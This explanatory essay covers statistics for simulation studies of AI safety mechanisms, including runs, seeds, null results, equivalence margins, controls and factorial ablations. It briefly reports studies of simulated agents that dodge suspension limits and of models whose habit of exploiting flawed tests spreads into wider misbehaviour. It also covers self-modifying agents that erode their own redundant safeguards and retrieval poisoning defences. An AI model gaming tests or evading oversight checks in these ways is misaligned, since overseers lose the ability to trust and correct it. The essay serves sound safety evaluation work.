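# Statistical rigor in simulation studies of AI safety interventions

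## What these simulations are and why a null result is hard to read

In a simulation study of an AI safety intervention, researchers put a population of artificial agents into a shared environment, run it with a safety mechanism on and again with it off, and compare the outcomes. The mechanism might be a random audit, a tax on transactions, a circuit breaker that suspends agents whose conduct looks harmful, or a rule that blocks certain actions. Researchers can remove a safeguard in a simulation and replay the same situation a hundred times, which a live deployment does not allow. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, describes the need for realistic and reproducible test environments as a bottleneck for safety work on systems where many parties' agents interact.

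Some of these experiments end in a null result, where the outcome looks much the same with the mechanism on or off. The mechanism may be useless, or the study may have been unable to detect an effect.

### Scripted, language-model and trained agents

Scripted agents follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance. For example, an honest trader completes its tasks and a cheat skips them, while a pseudo-random number generator supplies the variation. A *run* is one complete execution of the simulation, such as 20 rounds of trading among five agents. The *seed* is the number that starts the generator and determines its draws, so running the same scripted simulation twice with seed 42 gives the same output. Each run takes little compute, so a study can have hundreds of them. But scripted agents react to a safety mechanism only in the ways the programmer foresaw.

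Populations of language-model agents behave more freely and cost far more to run. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) built a town of ten agents, all running on the same Grok model, that could work, talk and vote but also steal, punch, intimidate and burn down buildings. They ran each condition three to five times. Reusing a seed did not reproduce a run, because the seed fixed only the random choices of the town's engine and the language model is not deterministic. With no rules enforced, three runs under identical conditions each produced between 0 and 33 crimes. In a later experiment, one run hit its US$10 spending limit five simulated hours before the end, and the researchers had to repeat it with a higher limit.

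Cost also affects the design of other studies. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a social simulation framework, ran its rule-based control ten times per task but each language model only three times. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) needed 100 runs for each of three attack profiles, which was too expensive with a language model, so it used a short scripted function instead. The function repeats a correct answer if one is in the agent's context and otherwise says it doesn't know, though it sometimes passes on an attacker's answer. Its behaviour looked similar to the real model's, but a scripted function can only show dynamics that its designers knew to write into it.

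Other researchers train their agents inside an environment, usually by reinforcement learning, and then test them. Each training run is then a single sample, however many test questions the finished agent answers. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide whether to speak up in a group conversation, and measured how much its decision depended on its own written reasoning. Three training runs with the same reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each figure was statistically significant on its own, so a team that trained once could have reported a confident finding in either direction. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used four or five reinforcement-learning runs per condition for this reason. It found that training on about 56,000 synthetic documents, which presented exploiting flawed tests as compatible with good values, did not stop that habit from spreading into wider misbehaviour.

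### SWARM

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) introduced SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems), an open-source simulator of a small economy. One agent proposes an interaction to another, the simulator records it as accepted or rejected, and governance rules add costs or suspend agents. The main experiments use scripted agents, run on a laptop, and give identical results when rerun with the same seed. SWARM is a good worked example because the published tables give a mean and a spread for every setting in five sweeps, so readers can redo the arithmetic.

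Honest agents (H) make good progress on tasks. Opportunists (O) do less work and tolerate mistakes. Deceptive agents (D) produce almost nothing of value but inflate the signals that make an interaction look good, and adversarial agents (A) actively cause damage. Adaptive adversaries (AA) behave well for a while after a suspension, then go back to causing harm. Cautious agents (C) deal only with partners who have a clean history, cautious reciprocators (CR) also copy their partner's conduct, and threshold dancers (TD) try to stay just within the suspension limit.

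SWARM gives each interaction a score *v* between −1 and +1. Task progress has a weight of 0.4 in the score, and rework, verifier penalties and the partner's engagement have weights of 0.2 each. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−2v)) converts the score into a probability that the interaction was beneficial, and *toxicity* is the average of 1 − p over accepted interactions. *Welfare* is a total over the whole run. Aiersilan and Savitt give no formula for it, but it behaves like the sum of the agents' payoffs. Each payoff is a share of the expected surplus plus a reputation bonus, minus taxes, penalties and any harm charged to the agent.

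The mechanisms are what Aiersilan and Savitt call governance levers. They varied five of them, one at a time:

| Lever | What it does | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | Takes a share of the transfer in each interaction | 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 |
| Circuit breaker | Freezes an agent whose running toxicity passes a threshold, or who has too many violations | 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.80 |
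| Random audit | Checks an interaction with a set probability and fines violations | 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 |
| Reputation decay | Multiplies every reputation by this number after each epoch (1.0 means no decay) | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 1.0 |
| Harm internalization | Charges each agent this fraction of the expected harm | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 |

In experimental design, the audit probability is a *factor*, a feature the experimenter varies, and 0.25 is one of its five *levels*. A *cell* is one combination of levels, such as an audit probability of 0.25 with a tax of 0.10, a breaker threshold of 0.35 and a decay of 0.85. SWARM has five runs in every cell, one for each of the seeds 42, 123, 456, 789 and 1024.

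Besides the sweeps, there are seven ready-made scenarios, each with 20 epochs of 15 steps. The payoff column gives the gain from a beneficial interaction, the loss from a harmful one, and the harm to everyone else.

| Scenario | Agents | Payoffs | Decay | Audit | Breaker | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3H 1O 1D | 2.0 / 1.0 / 2.0 | 1.00 | none | none | 0 |
| Strict governance | 3H 2O 1D 1A | 2.5 / 1.5 / 3.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
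| Adaptive governance | 4H 2O 1A | 2.0 / 1.0 / 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial red team | 4H 2A 2AA | 3.0 / 1.5 / 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Misalignment sweep | 4H 2O 2A 1D 1C | 2.0 / 1.0 / 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Threshold dancer | 2H 3CR 3TD | 2.0 / 1.0 / 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Collusion detection | 3H 2O 3A | 3.0 / 1.5 / 3.0 | 0.95 | none | 0.60 | 0.05 |

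The agents, payoffs and rules all change between scenarios. Strict governance adds four active levers to the baseline, but it also adds another opportunist, an adversary and 50% more harm per bad interaction. The two scenarios have the same average toxicity, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of governance. The levers may have done nothing, or they may have offset the damage from a worse population.

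### Spread, error and p-values

In an invented example, five runs of one cell give toxicities of 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32, with a mean of 0.30. The *standard deviation*, which measures how far single runs scatter around the mean, is 0.0158. The *standard error* measures how much the mean would vary if someone repeated the whole five-run study. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so here it is 0.0158/√5 = 0.0071.

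A 95% *confidence interval* is a range built by a method that captures the true mean in 95% of repeated studies. With many runs, it extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the sample mean. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the multiplier from the t-distribution rises to 2.78 and the interval runs from 0.280 to 0.320.

Papers report all three quantities after a "±" sign, often without a label. For these five runs they are 0.016, 0.007 and 0.020. Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that a bar of one standard error each way covers the true value only about 68% of the time, though many readers assume it almost always does. He also warns that the 1.96 multiplier works poorly in small samples.

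Aiersilan and Savitt report population standard deviations in SWARM's tables. This version divides the sum of squared deviations by n and describes only the runs already done. To estimate how much further runs would vary, readers need the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1. With five seeds, the sample value is √(5/4) = 1.118 times larger, so a published ±0.0105 becomes ±0.0117 (calculated here from the published table). Anyone who computes a standard error or a required number of runs from SWARM's tables has to make this correction first.

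A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the mechanism made no difference. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) compared governed with unconstrained populations, using five seeds for each, and the two sets of runs did not overlap on its measures of autonomy, integrity and fairness. There are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and only two of them separate the runs perfectly, one in each direction, so the p-value is 2/252, or 0.0079. This is the lowest p-value that a two-sided test using only the runs' ranks can give with five runs per group, however large the effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.40 means only that differences at least this large would occur 40% of the time if the mechanism made no difference. It does not mean that the mechanism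 has a 40% chance of being useless, and it is not evidence that the effect is zero.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review did not cover simulation studies, but they have similar gaps. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier work with language-model agents for relying on single runs, and uses 30 itself. *The Energy Society* (2026), a study of cooperation under scarcity, used five seeds per setting, found large variation between runs, and lists statistical power as a limitation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues decided that three to five runs were too few for significance tests and reported counts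 instead, which is honest but leaves readers to judge which differences are noise.

### Four explanations of "no effect"

Education researchers faced this problem earlier, after two decades of randomized trials in which many programmes showed no benefit. *A Framework for Learning From Null Results* (Jacob, Doolittle and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes trials that found no impact from trials whose estimate of the impact was unreliable. Simulations need at least two more categories. In SWARM, for example, raising the audit probability from zero to one half left toxicity at about 0.30.

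The mechanism may really have no effect. Of the four explanations, only this one justifies discarding the mechanism. An equivalence test can establish it, but a high p-value cannot. The researcher chooses beforehand the smallest effect that would change a decision, say 0.02 on the toxicity scale, and then checks whether the data rule out effects that large or larger. An interval for the difference from −0.005 to +0.008 rules them out, but an interval from −0.03 to +0.04 does not. Sometimes reading the code is enough, because it shows that the simulator's equations contain no path from the mechanism to the outcome.

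A null result may also mean that the study was too small. Given the published mean and range, the three unregulated runs in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' first experiment must have had 0, 4 and 33 crimes, which gives a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 18. A mechanism that halved crime would lower the mean by about six, but the difference in means between two sets of three runs this variable has a standard error of nearly 15 (both calculated here). A study of this size would almost always miss the effect. A power calculation before the first run shows how many runs are needed to detect it.

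A third possibility is that the mechanism never engaged. Hyland-Wood and colleagues' second experiment compared two ways to prove a reported crime: witness evidence, which often failed, and a signed log, which never did. The totals were nearly equal, at 267 and 260 crimes. But agents had to walk to a police station to file a report, and they reported only 43 crimes under the first system and 11 under the second, so the quality of the proof could hardly affect the totals. For the next experiment, the researchers let agents report from anywhere and committed in advance to treating the comparison as invalid unless reports per crime went up. Reporting rose to about one crime in three under both systems. The signed log now had fewer crimes in four of five pairs of runs, and 118 against 154 in total. This test was fairer but not conclusive, since a fair coin gives four or more heads in five tosses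 19% of the time. The mechanism may also have failed to engage in SWARM, where circuit-breaker thresholds of 0.65 and 0.80 give identical results to the last printed digit, as they would if no agent's running toxicity ever reached 0.65. With little extra work, researchers can check for this problem by counting how often the mechanism fires and setting a minimum before they look at the outcome.

Finally, the toxicity measure may have been unable to show an effect. SWARM's formula limits toxicity to between 0.12 and 0.88, and much of that range is hard to reach. An interaction with no task progress but perfect marks on the other signals has a toxicity of 0.23. Raising progress to 0.8, the honest agents' average, lowers toxicity only to 0.14 (all figures calculated here from the published formula). So a mechanism that made every deceptive agent with that profile honest would lower the average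 by less than 0.1. Toxicity is also averaged over accepted interactions, so a circuit breaker that halved the number of good and bad interactions alike would halve the total harm without changing toxicity.

A measure can also move for the wrong reason. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' unregulated town, the two runs with few crimes were the two in which most agents had died. Researchers can check for both faults before the main experiment by making a change that must matter, such as replacing honest agents with adversarial ones, and seeing whether the measure responds by a plausible amount and in the right direction.

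## Deciding what effect would matter and checking that the mechanism can act

Before the first run, researchers should write down one primary outcome, the comparison they will make, and the *smallest effect of interest*, which is the smallest change in the outcome that would alter a decision. They should also check that the mechanism can affect that outcome in their simulator. In SWARM's sweep of harm internalization, the mechanism could not affect toxicity, so no number of runs would have found an effect.

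### One outcome and one comparison

SWARM offers several outcome measures, which can lead to different conclusions. In its adversarial red-team scenario, interactions stopped completely after an early phase of exploitation. Average toxicity was still 0.308, close to the baseline's 0.300, because the average covers only the interactions that took place. Total expected harm, which adds up the harm from every accepted interaction, might be a better measure for a researcher concerned with damage to outsiders, and the number of interactions could be used to study collapse. Either choice is defensible, but a team that picks an outcome after seeing the results for all of them has several chances to find a difference by luck.

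The comparison also needs to be specific enough to test. For example, a study could test whether raising the audit probability from 0 to 0.25 in the strict-governance population lowers average toxicity over 20 epochs by at least 0.02. The question "Does auditing help?" is too vague to test.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, worked this way with AI agents that repair software. Some agents started work directly, while others first wrote a plan, either with or without seeing the bug report. The protocol for the experiment on access to the report named one primary comparison, between planning with the report and direct work, and two secondary ones. It also required a valid outcome from all 1,200 runs. One run had no valid outcome, so Zhang and colleagues classed the whole experiment as supporting evidence, even though their conclusions were the same whether they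 counted that run as a success or a failure.

### Harm, exposure and cost

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of statistical practice, gives the example of a school district testing a reading app. The district decides beforehand that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the licences and the teachers' time. In one imagined trial with 100 pupils per group, scores rise by 0.30 standard deviations. In another with 10,000 per group, they rise by 0.03. Both trials have a p-value of 0.034, so without the 0.2 threshold both results would simply count as significant. With the threshold, the second trial shows that the app is not worth buying. The first leaves that question open, because its 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.58 and so includes gains both below and above 0.2.

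For a safety mechanism, the same reasoning needs three inputs: the harm from one bad event, the number of events exposed to the mechanism, and the mechanism's cost. Suppose a marketplace handles 100,000 agent transactions a month, each harmful one costs outsiders $2, and auditing costs $4,000 a month. The audit pays for itself if it prevents 2,000 harmful transactions, which is 2 in every 100. So the smallest effect of interest is

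cost ÷ (transactions × harm) = 4,000 ÷ (100,000 × 2) = 0.02.

If the same audit covered a million transactions, the answer would be 0.002. If each harmful transaction also cost $200, it would be 0.00002. A mechanism against severe harm can therefore be worth having even when its effect is far too small for a five-seed study to detect.

These inputs are usually rough, and people will disagree about the harm. A study can repeat the calculation with a low and a high estimate and plan for the smaller effect. The calculation should also include any losses the mechanism causes for honest users. In SWARM, raising the audit probability from 0 to 0.25 lowered welfare from 111.89 to 108.50.

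A 0.02 drop in SWARM's toxicity score means two fewer harmful interactions per hundred only if the simulator's probabilities match real frequencies. Aiersilan and Savitt list the lack of such calibration as a limitation.

A tight budget doesn't justify choosing a larger effect. If a team can detect only changes of 0.05 or more within its budget, but a change of 0.02 would matter, the study can't answer the question, and the team should know that before running it.

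### Helping, doing no harm and making no difference

These are three different claims, and each needs its own limit. In the table's toxicity example, a fall of 0.02 would make the intervention worthwhile, and the researchers would tolerate a rise of at most 0.005.

| Claim | What the confidence interval must show |
|---|---|
| The mechanism helps enough to matter | Toxicity falls by more than 0.02 across the whole interval |
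| It does no harm | The interval excludes any rise of 0.005 or more |
| It makes no difference | The interval excludes both a fall of 0.02 or more and a rise of 0.005 or more |

An interval from a fall of 0.03 to a rise of 0.003 supports the claim of no harm but not the other two claims. The limits are unequal because a safety mechanism that makes things worse defeats its purpose, which is a more serious failure than wasting money on one that does slightly too little.

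Studies most often go wrong by treating a non-significant rise in failures as evidence of no harm. *PresenceBench* (2026) tested language models that adapt their answers to signals about the user's state. Human raters found that 6 of 72 cases fell below the minimum safety standard with adaptation, compared with 1 of 72 without it. The difference of 6.9 percentage points was not significant (p = 0.116), and its 95% interval ran from −0.6 to +15.7. *PresenceBench* rightly claims neither that adaptation reduces safety nor that it improves it. If a developer would accept at most two extra failures per hundred cases, these data would fall far short of showing that adaptation is acceptable, because they are compatible with almost sixteen.

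### Two published margins

A study that sets out to show no difference has to justify its equivalence margin, the limits within which it treats a difference as negligible. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) asked 47 people to rate ten models' answers to 62 questions against expert references. Eight models deviated from the references by 77.6% to 80.5%. With a margin of 5 percentage points, all 28 pairs among the eight counted as equivalent.

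Aledhari and colleagues say they chose the 5-point margin on substantive grounds. They argue that because the two best models were 30 to 48 points ahead of the rest, a difference of 5 would be about ten times smaller and would hardly matter to someone choosing a model. This argument is weak because the gap is a result of the study, so it could not have justified a margin fixed in advance. With two different models at the top, the same reasoning would have given another number. The gap was also only 19.2 points on questions of professional knowledge. And a 5-point difference could still matter despite being much smaller than the gap.

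A better defence of the margin would start from the rating scale and ask whether users would notice the difference. Five points of deviation equal 0.2 points on the study's five-point scale (calculated here from the published formula). Aledhari and colleagues also repeated the test with other margins, which helps readers who disagree with their choice. At 3 points, 24 of the 28 pairs still passed.

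Zhang and colleagues fixed a margin of 10 percentage points for their primary comparison in the protocol. They acknowledge in the appendix that the archived records contain no rationale for it based on deployment costs or statistical power. Informed planning was 10.0 points worse than direct work, exactly on the margin, with a 95% interval from −20.4 to 0. The missing rationale mattered little here because the margin would have had to be nearly 20 points for the test to pass (calculated here from the published interval). If the result had been −4 with a narrow interval, the claim of equivalence would have depended entirely on the unjustified margin.

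The arbitrary margin fixed early is safer than the reasoned one that depends on the results, because the data can't influence it. But neither study describes the harm that a difference the size of its margin would do to anyone.

### Why margins belong in natural units

Many researchers set margins in standardized units instead. The most common is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Such a scale works for Patra and Jha's school district because the standard deviation there describes how much pupils differ, which the researchers don't control. In a simulator, it usually describes how much results vary between seeds, and the researchers control much of that variation. For example, making each run four times as long halves the standard deviation of average toxicity if the interactions are independent. This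 doubles *d* even though the mechanism works no better.

In SWARM's tax sweep, toxicity rose from 0.2936 with no tax to 0.3131 with a 30% tax, a change of about 0.02. The *d* is 2.7 (calculated here from the published table, with sample standard deviations), more than three times the conventional threshold for a large effect. Such a high *d* can be misleading, because in the marketplace example the same change would be barely large enough to matter.

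Aiersilan and Savitt report a *d* of 11.30 for the welfare gain in one companion experiment. Mean welfare in the two conditions differed by more than eleven standard deviations, so the difference was clearly not noise, but *d* does not measure how much welfare the agents gained. The accompanying figure of +137% is also hard to interpret without the starting value, because welfare in SWARM can be close to zero or negative.

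Standardized measures for proportions have a similar problem. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a safety layer meant to make models refer users to help when appropriate. It set the smallest clinically meaningful effect at a Cohen's *h* of 0.20. That corresponds to an increase in proper responses from 50% to 60%, or from 90% to 95% (both calculated here), and a clinician might value these improvements very differently.

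When an analysis needs a ratio, researchers can translate it into percentage points. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which studied code review for changes written by AI agents and by people, set the smallest effect that would matter in one test at an odds ratio of 1.15. For another test, which divides the odds ratio for agents by the one for people, it set a ratio of 1.25. It explained that both correspond to a change of about one percentage point for each tenfold increase in the size of the software project. Readers who know code review can judge a change of one comment in a hundred more easily than an odds ratio.

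### The harm-internalization sweep

Even a well-chosen margin is useless if the mechanism has no path to the outcome. In SWARM's internalization sweep, Aiersilan and Savitt charged each agent a fraction ρ of the expected harm from its interactions:

| ρ | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3150 ± 0.0062 | 262.14 ± 13.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.3150 ± 0.0062 | 229.18 ± 11.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.3150 ± 0.0062 | 163.24 ± 9.23 |
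| 0.5 | 0.3150 ± 0.0062 | 97.32 ± 8.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.3150 ± 0.0062 | 31.38 ± 8.64 |
| 1.0 | 0.3150 ± 0.0062 | −67.51 ± 12.27 |

The payoff equation explains both columns. An agent that proposes an interaction receives

payoff = θS − τ − c − ρE + wr,

where S is the expected surplus, θ the proposer's share of it, τ the payment to the partner, c the governance costs, E the expected harm and wr the reputation bonus. S and E both depend on p, the probability that the interaction was beneficial, and the scripted agents draw the signals behind p from fixed distributions. An honest agent's task progress, for example, comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1, whatever the agent has to pay. So ρ changes the payoff, but the payoff does not change what the agent does next. The same interactions take place with the same values of p, and toxicity, the average of 1 − p, stays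 where it was.

Such an effect is *zero by construction*, because the simulator gives the mechanism no way to change the outcome. The welfare figures confirm this. Welfare falls in a straight line as the charge rises, which it would not do if agents changed their behaviour in response. A line through the first and last values predicts the four in between to within 0.01. The standard deviations also fit a model in which each seed's welfare is a fixed amount minus ρ times a fixed harm, since three of them are enough to predict the other three to within 0.01 (both calculated here from the published table). In effect, the sweep's 30 runs contain five toxicity results, one per seed, each repeated six times.

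Running more seeds would not help, because the difference in toxicity between ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 would still be exactly zero for every seed. The study would pass an equivalence test with any margin but still provide no evidence about agents that respond to costs. Aiersilan and Savitt correctly explain the flat toxicity and list unresponsive agents as a limitation. But they also conclude that redistributing costs does not by itself improve safety, and this follows only for agents that ignore costs.

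Their audit sweep has a similar problem. Auditing hardly affected toxicity, and they suggest that low audit rates may already deter as much as possible, or that penalties may be too weak to change behaviour. The first explanation can't be right, because toxicity was about the same when the audit probability was zero. The second would require agents that respond to larger fines, and these agents don't respond to fines.

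However, published equations may not show every way a setting affects the simulation. A transaction tax is also a charge on payoffs, yet toxicity rose with the tax, so the tax must affect the interactions in a way that the equations leave out. The safest check is to run one seed at the two extreme settings and compare the event logs. If the logs differ only in the payoffs, the effect is zero by construction.

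### Giving the agents a way to respond

Charging for harm can reduce toxicity once agents are able to refuse bad interactions. Suppose each agent accepts an interaction only if its share of the surplus exceeds its charge for harm. SWARM's scenarios with this level of harm have a gain of 2, a loss of 1, a harm of 2 and an equal split. Leaving out taxes, transfers and reputation, an agent then breaks even when the interaction's toxicity is

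1 ÷ (1.5 + 2ρ)

Agents with no internalization (ρ = 0) refuse interactions with a toxicity above 0.67, a limit calculated here from the payoff equation. The same calculation gives limits of 0.40 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.29 at full internalization (ρ = 1). Average toxicity at full internalization would therefore have to be below 0.29, compared with 0.315 in the published sweep.

Aiersilan and Savitt used Mesa, a toolkit for simulating populations of agents, to run a companion experiment with an adaptive acceptance threshold. The adaptive threshold combined with internalization reduced toxicity by 34% and raised welfare by 137%. They also report that welfare recovered substantially when agents could learn to improve their work after a rejection.

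This shows that the flat line in the main sweep came from the agents' scripts, but the 34% can't be attributed to internalization alone, because the comparison was with fixed acceptance thresholds and so the acceptance rule changed too. Isolating the effect of internalization would require comparing runs with and without it under the same adaptive rule. Part of the welfare gain may also be arithmetic. At full internalization, any interaction above the break-even point gives the agents a net loss, so refusing it raises welfare even if nobody behaves better.

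### Checking that the mechanism fired

A mechanism that could affect the outcome may still never act. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents limits of 12,000 or 24,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Agents that worked directly solved 59.6% of tasks under both limits, but they used far fewer tokens than either limit allowed, so this result doesn't show that extra capacity is worthless. Agents that first planned without seeing the bug report hit the lower limit in 46.2% of runs and the higher one in 0.8%. Their success rate rose from 36.2% under the lower limit to 51.2% under the higher one.

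They also counted how many agents reached the repair stage. With the lower limit, 67 of the 240 runs with informed planning ended before any repair began. The planners' 10-point disadvantage includes these runs, which matters to anyone deciding whether to drop planning or raise the limit.

SWARM needs a similar count for its circuit breaker. The results at toxicity thresholds of 0.65 and 0.80 could match because the breaker never tripped, or because it froze the same agents at the same moments under both settings. The second would happen if the adversary's running toxicity was always above 0.80 and everyone else's stayed below 0.65. An appendix gives adversarial agents an average p of 0.098, or a toxicity of 0.90, which would trip the breaker at both thresholds. That figure is doubtful, because the published formula can't produce a p below 0.12. The breaker also freezes agents for repeated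 violations, whatever the toxicity threshold.

A count of freezes by agent and cause would answer the question. Adding a setting to the sweep with the breaker switched off would also help. If it gave the same results as 0.80, the breaker had no effect at 0.80.

### Positive and negative controls

A *positive control* is a change with a known effect, which a working experiment should detect. The acceptance rule above would be a good one for SWARM, because the equations give both the direction of the effect and a limit that toxicity must stay under. The breaker sweep happens to include another. Lowering the threshold from 0.65 to 0.35 reduced toxicity by 0.027, so measured toxicity can change in the same scenario where auditing changed it by only 0.001.

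*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) shows how a study without such a control can mislead. Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulated the participants of two survey experiments in which people read a message about how many others support action on climate change. The simulation matched the human results on three of four main measures, within a margin of 0.10 standard deviations. But the message had barely changed what the human participants intended to do, so a simulation that ignored it would have passed all four tests. Two other models passed one of the tests with an effect in the wrong direction.

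As a positive control, Shao and colleagues tested whether people who had most underestimated public support also revised their beliefs the most. The simulation passed, with a slope of −0.162 against −0.182 in humans. But its average change in belief was 0.065 standard deviations, against 0.351 in humans. A simulation that responds far too weakly can still pass a control that checks only the direction of the response, so the control should also check for the expected size.

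A *negative control* is a comparison that should show no effect, such as two sets of runs under identical conditions. In a scripted simulator, repeating a seed with the same settings should reproduce every number. Researchers can also add a placebo, such as audits with a fine of zero, to check that switching on the mechanism has no side effects in the software.

Repeating a condition shows how much a language model's results vary when the experimenter changes nothing. Zhang and colleagues ran the direct-work condition in two experiments with the same tasks, models and token limits. At the lower limit, the success rate was 59.6% in one experiment and 55.4% in the other. At the higher limit, it was 59.6% and 52.9%. These gaps of 4.2 and 6.7 points (calculated here from the published counts) could be due to chance or to a change in the hosted models. A researcher who tested a mechanism in one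 experiment and took the control group from the other could mistake such a gap for an effect of the mechanism.

### Floors, ceilings and faulty counts

An outcome near the end of its scale leaves little room for change. Shao and colleagues also simulated an experiment in which groups pool facts to reach a decision. In the human version, a language-model facilitator raised the average number of facts mentioned by 2.9 out of 30. The simulated groups already mentioned 27.24 facts without a facilitator, so even a perfect facilitator could have added only 2.76, less than the average gain in the human version.

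A short pilot can find such problems. Zhang and colleagues ran direct work three times on each of 160 candidate tasks. They excluded the 90 tasks on which the agent failed every time, because a harmful mechanism can't lower a success rate that is already zero. The agent succeeded every time on another 48, and the final set of 40 included 18 of these. Such tasks can reveal harm, but they leave little room for a mechanism to help.

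The pilot should also check the measure's accuracy separately with the mechanism on and off. In the group experiment, GPT-4o counted the facts and a human coder checked a sample. For the five groups simulated with a Mistral model, GPT-4o counted an average of 0.20 more facts than the human. But on average it counted 0.67 too many without the facilitator and 0.50 too few with it. Those errors alone would make the facilitator look 1.17 facts worse than it was, though five groups are too few to estimate this bias reliably.

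## Varying several mechanisms at once: factorial designs

Real systems usually have several safety mechanisms, and developers want to know what each one contributes. They commonly change one mechanism at a time, either adding each one alone to a system that has none or removing each one alone from the full set. Machine-learning researchers call the removal method an *ablation*. *NanoResearch* (2026), an AI system that plans and runs research projects, has a written rule against combining several changes in one ablation, on the grounds that nobody could then tell which change mattered.

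A *factorial design* changes several factors at once but keeps their effects separable by running every combination of their levels. Two mechanisms, A and B, give four cells: neither, A alone, B alone and both. B is on equally often with and without A, so it can't distort the comparison between runs with A and runs without it.

### Two mechanisms and four cells

In an invented example, these percentages of interactions cause harm:

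| | B off | B on |
|---|---|---|
| A off | 30 | 22 |
| A on | 24 | 21 |

Adding A to the unprotected system reduces harm by 6 points, but removing A from the fully protected system increases it by only 1 point. Both measurements are correct, and they differ because A does less when B is already there.

The *main effect* of a mechanism is the average of its effects with the other mechanism off and on:

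main effect of A = ½ × [(24 − 30) + (21 − 22)] = −3.5

main effect of B = ½ × [(22 − 30) + (21 − 24)] = −5.5

The *interaction* is the difference between A's effect with B on and its effect with B off:

interaction = (21 − 22) − (24 − 30) = 5

Swapping A and B in this formula gives the same answer. If the two effects simply added up, harm with both mechanisms on would be 30 − 6 − 8 = 16, but it is 21, 5 points higher.

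Which effect to use depends on the decision. For a system that will always have B, the effect of A is 1 point. The main effect of 3.5 is not the effect of A either with B or without it. It is more useful when the interaction is small, or when some deployments will have B and others won't. If a paper reports all four cell means, readers can calculate whichever effect they need.

In a regression that includes the interaction, the coefficient for A depends on how the analyst codes the factors. If "off" is 0 and "on" is 1, the coefficient is −6, which is the effect of A with B off. If the codes are −½ and +½, the coefficient is −3.5, which is the main effect of A.

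Two mechanisms can show an interaction without interfering with each other. Suppose two filters each independently catch half of harmful transactions. Harm falls from 40 to 20 with either filter and to 10 with both, so the interaction is 10 points, because the second filter has less left to catch. In the first example, independent filters would have left 30 × (24/30) × (22/30) = 17.6. The actual figure is 21, so A and B must catch more of the same cases than independent filters would.

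### How ablations miss overlapping safeguards

In the first example, removing A lowers protection by 1 point and removing B lowers it by 3. These effects add up to only 4 of the 9 points of protection. A small study could easily miss the 1-point change and report that A does nothing. If A and B caught exactly the same cases, both ablations would show no effect, and a team that removed both mechanisms because of these results would lose all its protection.

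*Masked Erosion* (2026) studies this danger in AI agents that modify themselves, where an automatic test decides whether to accept each change. Redundant safeguards can disappear one by one because the remaining ones still block the harm, so the test misses each loss. In a variant without redundancy, each of four kinds of trap had exactly one safeguard that could block it. The harm rate was 0 with every safeguard, 0.83 with none, and between 0.08 and 0.34 when any single safeguard was deleted. An audit with 120 runs per version rejected all 23 deletions that a simpler test had accepted. Testing single removals therefore works when safeguards don't overlap and the test has enough runs. But developers often add overlap on purpose, so that the system stays safe if one safeguard fails.

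The overlap between mechanisms can be large. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested three layers of defence for a question-answering system whose documents contained planted falsehoods. Filtering retrieved passages improved results by 0.435 on its own, but by only 0.148 when a second layer was already checking the answers. The filter removes the same poisoned passages that the second layer would have rejected, and the second layer still withholds some answers that would have been correct.

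Switching off all the layers together also fails to show what each one contributes. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) tested a language model that operates customer-management software. With all safety layers on, it completed 23 of 25 tasks and did nothing unsafe. When they switched off three layers at once (a filter that hides forbidden actions, a check on the inputs, and a step that asks a person to confirm), the model completed 17 tasks and twice changed the wrong customer's records.

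This comparison shows the joint value of the three layers. In the scenarios with forbidden actions, however, the results were equally safe either way, because the software's own permission checks stopped the three requests that the filter would have hidden. The filter would matter only where those checks were missing or faulty. Sohail and Haider leave single-layer ablations to future work, and even these could mislead. Asking which customer the user meant and asking for confirmation could each have prevented the wrong-customer errors, so removing only one might have produced no errors. Their plan usefully guards against this problem by counting how often the model proposes a forbidden action as well as how often one succeeds.

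Other mechanisms work only as a pair. For example, a monitor that flags suspicious transactions and a rule that blocks flagged transactions each do nothing alone. Adding either one alone shows no effect, while removing either one from the pair makes it appear responsible for the entire benefit.

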